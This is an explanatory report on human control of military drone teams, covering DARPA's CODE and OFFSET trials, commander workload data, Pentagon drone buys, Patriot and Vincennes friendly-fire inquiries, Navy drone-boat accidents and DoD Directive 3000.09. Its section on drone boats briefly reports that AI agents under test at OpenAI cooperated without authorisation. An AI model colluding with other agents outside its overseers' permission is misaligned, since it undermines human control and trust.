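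The Air Force has ordered both designs into production, as the FQ-42 and FQ-44, before answering all of these questions. It plans to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032, with the first entering service around the end of the decade. UA.News puts the budget request for fiscal year 2027 at $2.37 billion, including $1.37 billion for research and development. Airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit had already refuelled a YFQ-44A in July, during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. While the software is still easy to change, such units can test how many drones a pilot can manage, provided that they also record the missions that go wrong.

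## Drone groups in field trials and in war

In the CCA tests, a pilot commanded one or a few drones. Several years earlier, DARPA had tried larger groups in two programmes. CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) tested whether uncrewed aircraft could continue a mission together after losing contact with their commander. OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested whether one person could direct a large group of small robots through a town. Both used real vehicles against simulated enemies.

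### Continuing a mission without the commander

CODE was a response to the number of people needed to operate uncrewed aircraft. DARPA's *CODE* explains that most of these aircraft needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator in continuous control, along with numerous analysts who depended on the data link. If the link failed, an aircraft reverted to its last programmed mission (DARPA, 2019), which would be of little use if the target had moved.

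In early flights at China Lake, California, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon let the CODE software control the direction, height, speed and sensors of Tigershark drones. DARPA (2018) said these flights were mainly to set up infrastructure for later tests. More demanding tests followed at Yuma, Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. In February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four demonstration runs.

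A human mission commander gave the aircraft their objectives. The aircraft then shared information, divided the tasks, and searched for targets guarded by simulated air defences. When communications and satellite navigation failed, they kept following the commander's plan without live direction. New targets and threats appeared during the missions, so the aircraft had to reassign tasks themselves. They could have done this by auction, but DARPA did not say which method they used.

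This is good evidence that a small group can reorganise itself when nobody is available to do it. DARPA's announcements do not show how well the group did so, because they leave out how many targets the aircraft found and how often two of them went after the same one. DARPA could have measured how much the collaboration helped by also running the same missions with aircraft that reverted to their last programmed task.

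The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. If a Tigershark covers 400 metres while the group agrees on a new plan, an aircraft ten times as fast covers 4 kilometres. The testers scaled down the simulated threats to match the Tigersharks, so the demonstration did not test whether the software could work fast enough for the intended aircraft.

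It is also unclear who approved the simulated attacks. DARPA says that the aircraft engaged "pop-up" targets in scenarios without communications. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required a person to select the targets of semi-autonomous weapons, but the commander could not have selected a target that appeared after the link had failed. The commander may have authorised a type of target or an area beforehand, but the announcements do not describe any such authorisation.

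DARPA planned to hand the software to the Navy's aviation command in 2019, so that other services could adapt it to their own vehicles.

### A swarm in a mock town

OFFSET held six field experiments between 2017 and 2021. It aimed to let infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities (Steinquest, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021). For the last experiment, in November 2021, two teams led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN brought over 300 vehicles to an Army training town in Tennessee (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021).

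*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), written by members of the Raytheon team, gives the most detailed account. The swarm combined wheeled robots and small multi-rotor drones that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. It had to survey the buildings, use the results to find an important target, and then secure it.

Printed markers similar to QR codes represented the people and objects in the town. A vehicle read the number on a marker and looked up whether it meant a civilian, a hostile fighter, an explosive or a piece of intelligence. Some markers had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" an approaching vehicle, which then had to abandon its task until a simulated medic revived it. The markers made situation assessment much easier than it would be in a real city, where vehicles would have to distinguish civilians from fighters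 without them.

The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles, and saw a three-dimensional model of the town with their reported positions. The decisions were divided as follows:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The phases of the mission and the first tasks | The team, in a plan written beforehand |
| When each phase starts | The commander |
| Which further tasks to add, such as surveying a particular building | The commander |
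| Which vehicles carry out a task | A central computer, unless the commander chose them |
| The route, and how to get around an obstacle | Each vehicle |
| Where to go after being neutralised | Each vehicle, by a fixed rule |
| When to ask for a replacement because of a low battery | Each drone |

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the weather and the other team. When the commander ordered a survey of a building, the computer searched for nearby drones with cameras pointing the right way.

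The battery rule is the clearest example of a cooperation decision in the exercise. A drone with a low battery called for a replacement. If its post needed continuous watch, it stayed until the other drone arrived, and otherwise it left immediately. No person had to notice the problem or arrange the exchange, but the drone only followed rules its designers had set for when to request a replacement and what to do in the meantime.

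The group was less independent after simulated combat losses, when the commander had to work out how many vehicles were still active and give them new tasks. Judged by how it handled the loss of a few machines, the group behaved like a swarm when batteries ran low, but more like a set of separately directed robots when the enemy took vehicles out of action.

At OFFSET's third exercise, researchers tried a method that depended less on a central computer. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), a user marks regions that deserve more attention, and each vehicle keeps choosing movements that bring the swarm's actual coverage closer to the desired coverage. If the user wants the swarm to spend 60 per cent of its time around a market square, and it has so far spent only 40 per cent there, the vehicles will favour the square until the gap closes. If one of them fails, the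 gap grows and the others respond without anybody reassigning the lost vehicle's area. The researchers expected this to leave the user free for other work, but had not yet measured its effect on the user's mental load.

### How hard the commander worked

Adams and colleagues wanted to know whether directing so many vehicles would overload the commander. They measured the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, and recorded speech and background noise. Neural networks estimated mental, physical, auditory and speech workload from these signals. Every five seconds, the software combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

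The two commanders produced 12,181 usable scores over twelve shifts, of which 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. That is about half an hour out of 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues give 3.19 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total.) The average score was 47, and overload never lasted longer than 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

The average hides large differences between the shifts:

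| Period | Conditions | Scores in the overload range | Longest overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | Important visitors watching; 74 real vehicles sent out | 70 of 432 (16%) | 2 min 10 s |
| 16 November, remainder | Real vehicles and 30 virtual ones | 57 of 1,216 (5%) | 3 min 35 s |
| 17 November, midday | Strong wind and repeated network failures | 76 of 1,250 (6%) | 4 min 15 s |
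| 18 November, afternoon | Two commanders; 110 vehicles sent out between them | 0 of 1,046, for the one commander measured | None |

The number of vehicles does not explain these differences well. The longest overload, on 17 November, came while the team was restarting its software with only 30 virtual vehicles. Later that shift, the commander was using more than 100 virtual vehicles, and the scores rose but mostly stayed in the normal range. The highest share of overload for a whole shift was 9 per cent, on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room without any real vehicles.

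Workload depended more on what the commander was doing. Adams says in the interview that it rose while a commander was preparing a play and dropped once the order had gone out. Starting a prepared mission plan hardly changed it, since the commander only had to press a button. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when repeatedly having to choose individual vehicles. This happened when the central computer could not be trusted to tell real drones from virtual ones, and a wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew.

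The fan-out formula shows why orders to groups are essential. If each vehicle needed 15 seconds of individual attention, a commander of 100 vehicles would have to leave each one alone for 99 × 15 seconds, or about 25 minutes, which is longer than the drones' battery life of 10 to 20 minutes. If the commander instead divided the vehicles into ten groups and gave each group one 15-second order, each group would have to work alone for only 9 × 15 = 135 seconds.

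### Doubts about the measurements

Directing a swarm through a headset is mainly visual work, and one commander rated vision as the largest part of the workload. But an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload and instead used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The visual workload score therefore could not rise when the commander had more to look at.

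The researchers calculated the score by adding up the components, dividing by 70.4 and multiplying by 100. If the true visual load on 16 November was 5 points above the model's average, every score should have been about 7 points higher, so every recorded score above 53 would have counted as overload. The average recorded score that day was 50. Judging by the spread of the scores, the commander would then have been overloaded for about a third of the shift instead of 8 per cent.

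Other errors probably pushed the scores up. The commander on 16 November reported high stress, which raises heart rate and breathing rate, and the software counted these increases as physical effort. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values around the average. The commanders' own ratings, taken about every ten minutes, averaged 33, which was lower than the software's scores. The finding that overload was brief is plausible, but the figure of 3 per cent is not precise.

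The commanders were also unusually experienced with the system. Both had helped to develop it since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. One could repair a display fault in the middle of a mission. An infantry officer with a few days of training would probably need more time for every order and would have to call for help when the software failed.

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", and the exercise supports a limited version of that answer. Two experts could each direct about 100 vehicles, some of them virtual, without lasting overload, as measured by software. The exercise did not compare one commander with several on the same mission, so it cannot show how much a team loses by having only one. Results in the town were also uneven. Drones fell out of the sky in the wind on 17 November. The next day, a commander ordered five drones to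 deal with a marker that several vehicles had to approach together, but only one took off.

### The people behind one commander

Only the commander gave the swarm its tasks. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents, looked after the network and walked through the launch area to revive neutralised drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer and support staff. That team's commander planned the mission but did not direct the swarm personally.

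An army that wants to save personnel has to count all of these people. If one commander directs 100 drones but 19 other people prepare and maintain them, the army needs one person for every five drones. Machines could take over some of this work. At the final exercise, the company Sentien Robotics showed a carrier that can automatically launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones.

Real vehicles also got in each other's way. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains that the launch area grew with each exercise, but the space per vehicle did not necessarily grow. Drones also needed extra room because of errors in satellite positioning. A blocked drone first tried to find another route. If it failed, the commander could order a "nudge", which made it climb a fixed distance and plan its route again.

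On 16 November, the commander began clearing blockages earlier than usual because visitors were waiting to see the swarm spread out, and was overloaded within the first five minutes. Virtual vehicles could not block each other, so a commander had less to do with 100 of them than with 100 real ones. The workload in shifts that mixed real and virtual vehicles was therefore probably lower than it would be with a fully real swarm of the same size.

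### A prize for software that understands orders

OFFSET's commanders chose tactics from menus and drew areas with hand controllers. The Pentagon now wants commanders to be able to speak or type their orders. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in launching a competition. It offered up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle (DIU, 2026). Companies compete in a series of increasingly difficult sprints and must pass each one to continue.

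Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the Autonomous Warfare Group's director, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". This would shift the work of coordinating the aircraft from the commander to the software. In the patrol, the pilot might say, "Watch the north, but don't get too close." The software would have to determine which aircraft to send, how long it should stay and what distance is too close. If it chose 5 kilometres and the pilot meant 20, the aircraft could provoke the contact while following the order as the software interpreted it.

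The software could guard against this by displaying its interpretation before the aircraft move. But as with the Army's RoboLeader, the time spent checking could cancel the time saved. The software would need to require confirmation only when a misunderstanding could do serious harm.

Donovan also called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that person must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement does not specify which actions would need a person's approval or how the judges will measure understanding. A commander who can give orders to a whole fleet in one sentence may struggle to follow everything the vehicles then do. One useful test would be to interrupt the exercise and ask the commander where the vehicles are going and what they will do next.

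### What the Pentagon buys in bulk

The Pentagon's largest recent purchases of small drones have a more modest aim. The Drone Dominance Program, which began in December 2025, is meant to supply more than 200,000 drones by 2027. It has concentrated on cheap one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets. Military operators test the drones in trials called Gauntlets, and companies with higher scores receive larger orders.

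The first Gauntlet, a competition in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Selects 11 Finalists For Potential Orders After First Gauntlet* reports that 11 of the 25 companies originally selected to compete were successful. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties in the second Gauntlet, with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners.

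Range improved quickly between the two trials. Only 24 per cent of the drones in the first reached 10 kilometres, while all 11 types that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 kilometres. The published results omit the proportion of drones that hit their targets and how much the operators had to correct them.

The second Gauntlet tested long-range strikes and fighting in confined spaces. Neither Harper nor Military Times mentions a task that required drones to coordinate with each other, so a large order does not show that an army has a swarm.

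According to their manufacturers, some of these drones have autonomy in the last part of the flight. Neros Technologies, which received the largest order Military Times lists, for 14,000 drones, says its Archer AI can fly itself to a target an operator has selected. This helps when jamming or terrain cuts the radio link shortly before impact. Perennial Autonomy, with an order for 8,000, claims "precise, autonomous engagement" in the trials but does not explain which decisions its drones made.

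In the Neros design, a person chooses the target and the software only has to keep following it. The drone does not have to compare targets or consider what other drones are doing, so this is autonomy without teamwork. It still affects human control, because the longer the drone can fly by itself, the more the situation can change after the person's decision. For example, if the operator selects a truck and the link fails five seconds before impact, the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian then steps in front of the truck.

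Operators could use two such drones as a team by agreeing over the radio that one will attack the first vehicle in a column and the other the last. The operators would then be deciding how the drones cooperate. For the drones to decide this themselves, each would need to know which target the other had chosen, and to change its own choice if the other failed.

### Why reports from war are hard to interpret

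In war, unlike in the trials, an enemy jams links, sets up decoys and changes tactics after every attack. War also gives armies a strong incentive to automate. At the loss rate for Ukraine that Rickli and colleagues cite, an army has to replace more drones every week than OFFSET used in its whole final exercise. Companies also develop products for the war in Ukraine and then sell them elsewhere. Perennial, for example, developed its Merops interceptor for Ukrainian forces to use against Russian attack drones, and later won American orders.

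It is rarely possible to tell from battlefield footage who or what made each decision. If a video shows three drones hitting three vehicles within a minute, three pilots may have divided the targets by radio, or one operator may have launched drones with target-following software one after another. The drones may also have exchanged messages and divided the vehicles among themselves, which is the only one of the three cases that is a swarm.

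It is equally hard to establish what a person approved. An operator may have chosen each vehicle, approved a list that the software proposed, or only marked an area in which the drones could attack. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. When a manufacturer or an army calls such an attack autonomous, readers therefore need to know which of these decisions the machine made.

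The drones' message logs and the operators' commands could show whether a drone changed its target because of a message from another drone, and whether a person approved the change. Armies have good reasons to keep these logs secret, because an enemy could use them to learn how to interrupt the messages. Many logs are also lost with the drones. If drones that lost contact were more likely to crash, the surviving logs may overstate how well the drones stayed in contact.

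Even complete logs would not provide a fair comparison. If a unit with coordinating drones destroyed more vehicles than its neighbour, it might also have had better pilots or faced weaker jamming. An army could learn more by alternating between coordinated and separately flown drones on similar missions and recording failures as well as hits. Wartime commanders may be unwilling to do this because they would have to send some crews out with a method they believe is worse.

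The field trials therefore remain clearer evidence of cooperation than wartime use, although they covered only simple forms of it. CODE's aircraft redivided their tasks when new targets appeared, and OFFSET's drones called for replacements. Neither programme published results on harder choices, such as whether to send a message that could reveal the sender's position, or whether to wait for a commander who may no longer be able to answer.

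## Accident investigations

After a fatal accident, investigators can question the crew, examine the wreckage and read the machine's records, so they can reconstruct a decision in more detail than companies or armies usually publish about their tests. The best-documented cases of people and automation failing together involve air-defence systems that follow written rules and do not learn. Much like the pilot in the patrol, their crews had to deal with an unknown contact in very little time and could not easily reach their partners.

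### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army system whose radar and computers track targets and guide missiles to them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews' task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general duty to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about one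 minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

Several things could have prevented the mistake, and all of them failed:

| What could have identified the Tornado | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF reply | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning |
| An unencrypted IFF reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
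| Its flight path | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet |
| The wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| More time to watch it | The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

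The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited to fire, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The board was confident that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shoot-down. The unencrypted codes might not have helped, since a power failure could have stopped both kinds of reply.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including flight routes that did not account for the Patriots' positions. The board's list is more useful to designers because they cannot prevent every IFF failure but can make a battery less likely to fire when one occurs.

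The board wanted more research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between the people who plan airspace and those who use it. The commander who reviewed its work added that controllers should check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure.

### Two radars that agreed

Two days later, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

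On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary of the investigation did not explain the misidentification.

According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, the pulses of Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles. If this happened to White, the agreement between two batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the radars' errors were not independent.

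### Thousands of friendly flights for each missile

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If it recognised all nine real missiles and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile symbols would be wrong. If it mistook one flight in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, and more than four-fifths of the symbols would be wrong. The crew would need another source of information to tell which symbols were wrong.

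Other systems had such information but did not reliably share it. The board found that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the needed communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors. It wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". Encrypted IFF had also performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

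The board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and improving the shared air picture. It also wanted changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control over the battery. These recommendations depend on each other. With more control but the same information, the operators who fired on the Tornado would still have seen a missile symbol and no IFF reply.

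### Correct data, misread by the crew

A US Navy crew had made a similar mistake in 1988, although its data were largely correct. On 3 July, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its Aegis system, which links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, tracked an approaching aircraft. The aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles. It was Iran Air flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. The crew had decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar.

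The official inquiry found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, and investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. One explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which a crew that expects an attack unconsciously fits the evidence to that expectation. The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

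Later analysts put more weight on the display. According to Ding, it had no indicator for how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, although Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had argued for one. Sailors had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Another possibility is that the sailors mistook range for altitude. If an aircraft climbs from 9,000 to 12,000 feet while its distance falls from 15 miles to 9, a sailor who reads the range as the altitude will think it is descending.

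A third account is that the airliner's track number changed and the crew asked about the old one. Vincennes had been tracking the airliner as number 4474. Another American ship had given it the number 4131, and Aegis may have switched to that number automatically. The system did not alert the crew to the change. When they then asked about 4474, the number belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. If this account is right, every altitude in the system was correct, but the crew received the altitude of the wrong aircraft.

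Teams of machines will have to solve the same problem whenever they merge their tracks. If machine A labels a contact "track 12" and machine B's software renames it "track 7", a pilot who orders B to follow track 12 may send B after a different contact.

### Whether a person in the loop prevents error

People decided to fire on both the Tornado and the airliner, so having a person in the loop does not prevent every error. The Patriot crew had hardly any information that could contradict the machine, so their approval added little protection. The Vincennes crew had the information they needed on their own system but misread it.

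These cases do not show that human approval is useless. Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so their files omit the times when a crew doubted a missile symbol and held fire. To find out how many errors people catch, an army would have to record these decisions too.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the difference between the crews to training and doctrine. Patriot and Aegis have very similar modes. Both can identify tracks by themselves, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless a person stops them. But Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described its crews' training as rote drills. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them that parts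 of the system could fail.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's practice encouraged automation bias, which laboratory experiments have also measured. In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed its mistake. The Navy's practice was more sceptical, but the Vincennes crew still misread good data under stress.

The Army's findings support the part about Patriot. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports from a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

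The evidence about Aegis is weaker. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so the accident may have made the Navy more sceptical. The manual also tells crews to have as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that does not answer IFF, but to assume it is an enemy if time is short. A crew that followed this advice could have treated the silent Tornado just as the Patriot crew did. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes to a combination of many problems, some of them systemic.

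Ding looks for the causes much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors wrote the software from a fixed list of requirements, and its future users could comment only near the end, when changes were expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis requirements included a single meeting of a few hours. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training.

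The two explanations are compatible, since training can compensate for a bad display only up to a point. Investigators cannot tell from the accidents whether training or the display matters more, because the crews differed in training, equipment and situation. Armed forces could learn more from a simulator experiment in which crews with each kind of training face the same contacts on both an old and an improved display.

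### From a few accidents to a rate

The Patriot case also shows how hard it is to calculate a risk from accidents, because the result depends on what is counted. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but in one of them the F-16 fired, not the Patriot. Of the 11 targets that Patriots fired at, two were friendly, or 18 per cent. Dividing the two losses by all coalition flights gives a risk of about one in 20,000. This last figure is too low for aircraft that flew near a battery, since other flights may never have come within range.

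Chance also has a large effect on such small numbers. Two losses in a war of that size are consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. If no Patriot had hit a friendly aircraft, the system would have looked safe even though its IFF, training and communications had the same faults.

Inquiries can reveal these faults only if investigators look for them and governments release the findings. Ding notes that the 153-page official report on the Vincennes accident mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. He argues that military boards tend to avoid examining the design process because their members do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot incidents is classified, and the board acknowledges in its summary that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

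Publication can also take a long time. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* explains that the Tornado inquiry was delayed partly because Britain had trouble obtaining American technical data in a usable format. The F/A-18 findings took more than 20 months to appear, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. In the meantime, batteries in another war could have repeated the same mistakes.

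### Drone boats off California

The US Navy had two accidents in quick succession while testing autonomous boats in 2025. On 23 June, support boats were towing several of them out of a harbour, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. One drone began to move, capsized its towboat and threw the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* cites a Navy spokesperson's preliminary finding that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine. The spokesperson did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

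Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. In that mode, the drone had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side.

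The captain had no way to take control of the drone. After he fell into the water, it turned and rushed back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up. The accident lasted three minutes.

The team later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its current mode prominently. These changes should help because they let people next to a drone see and control what it is about to do. The 80-metre rule also needs attention, because it makes sense in open water but is dangerous when a boat is under tow. Any run-time monitor has the same weakness, since its backup manoeuvre is safe only in the conditions its designers assumed.

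In July, a drone boat stalled during a test, and another hit it at speed while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a drifting grey one from its right, hitting a wave and riding up. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, attributes both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This explanation comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boat manufacturers declined to comment.

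The video does not show why the second boat failed to stop. Its software may not have detected the first boat, or may have predicted that the first boat would keep moving. The coordinating software may also have registered the stall without passing the information on. Investigators would need the messages between the boats to determine the cause, and each possible cause requires a different repair. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the autonomy software.

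Confusion about who is in control can be just as dangerous on a crewed ship. In 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Ding explains that the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode, in which crew members at different stations could take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. When one service passes control of a drone to another, the displays will need to make it obvious to everyone involved who has control.

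Machines can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test at OpenAI had cooperated with each other without authorisation in July.

### The YFQ-42A crash

A YFQ-42A, one of the collaborative combat aircraft, also crashed on 6 April 2026 after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. No one was injured. The manufacturer, General Atomics, paused flight tests and began an investigation. In its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), the company said it was premature to speculate about the cause. Reports at the time by Defense One, in *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026), and Breaking Defense did not give a cause either.

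On this evidence, the crash does not count for or against autonomous teaming. Any aircraft's engine can fail on take-off, and so can the flight control that keeps the aircraft stable. The accident would matter much more for teaming if the mission software had sent a dangerous command and the aircraft's safety monitor had failed to block it.

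## Rules for human oversight

A safety monitor can stop a dangerous manoeuvre but cannot judge whether an attack is lawful or sensible. Armed forces leave that judgement to people, who can exercise it at several points between software design and the review after a mission.

### Where people can intervene

| Point | What people decide | What they must know | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | What the software may do, and what it does when it loses contact | How it fails, including under jamming and deception | The machine follows the fallback that engineers built in |
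| Mission order | The area, duration and target types | Who else may be in the area during that time | The stored limits still apply, but nobody can tighten them |
| Approval or veto | Whether to attack a particular target | What the target is, how certain that is, and who is nearby | Without approval, no attack; without a veto, the attack goes ahead |
| Recall | Whether to stop the mission or an attack | Where each machine is, and whether the recall arrived | The machine continues until a stored limit stops it |
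| Review | Whether to change the orders, software or training | What each machine detected, received and did | Only records stored on board are complete |

When its communications link fails, a machine has only the instructions it already carries, so commanders have to put the most important limits into the design and the mission order.

The area and duration matter because they determine how many bystanders a machine will encounter. Suppose fishing boats enter the guarded area at an average rate of two an hour, and the software mistakes one in 50 for a hostile boat. A 15-minute order to attack hostile boats would lead to 0.01 mistakes on average, or one in every 100 missions. With a four-hour order, the same software would encounter an average of eight fishing boats and make 0.16 mistakes, or about one in every six missions.

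An approval and a veto differ most when the supervisor is too busy to respond. Suppose aircraft announce each attack 20 seconds before they fire, and delays in the link and display use up 3 of those seconds. A supervisor who needs 8 seconds to examine an attack can check two in the remaining 17. If ten announcements arrive together, the other eight attacks go ahead unexamined under a veto rule, but would not happen if each needed approval. Approval protects bystanders only if the supervisor examines the target before approving, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that supervisors always will.

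A recall may come too late, because many missiles, unlike drones, cannot turn back in flight. Designers can also make an approval expire after, say, two minutes unless the pilot renews it, which helps if the pilot has a change of mind but cannot contact the team. However, an enemy could then prevent attacks by jamming the link. Recalls also need protection against forgery, or an enemy imitating the pilot could recall the whole team.

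Each machine should store its messages and sensor data on board for the review, because records sent by radio would have gaps whenever the link failed.

### The American standard

The best-known national rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive replaced *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which set the same standard.

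The 2023 directive does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment." Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify such points. A single fixed level of human judgment would be hard to set, because a ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile while a drone may search for tanks for an hour. But without a minimum, officials could call almost any level appropriate.

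The directive is more precise about categories of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track them, propose them to the operator, and time the shot.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also do this, but its operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

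Just Security, an online journal on law and security, roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with having a person in the loop, and the operator-supervised category with having a person on the loop.

Weapons in all these categories must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get input from the operator before continuing. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. After the first operational tests, engineers must test further changes to make sure critical safety features still work.

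Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

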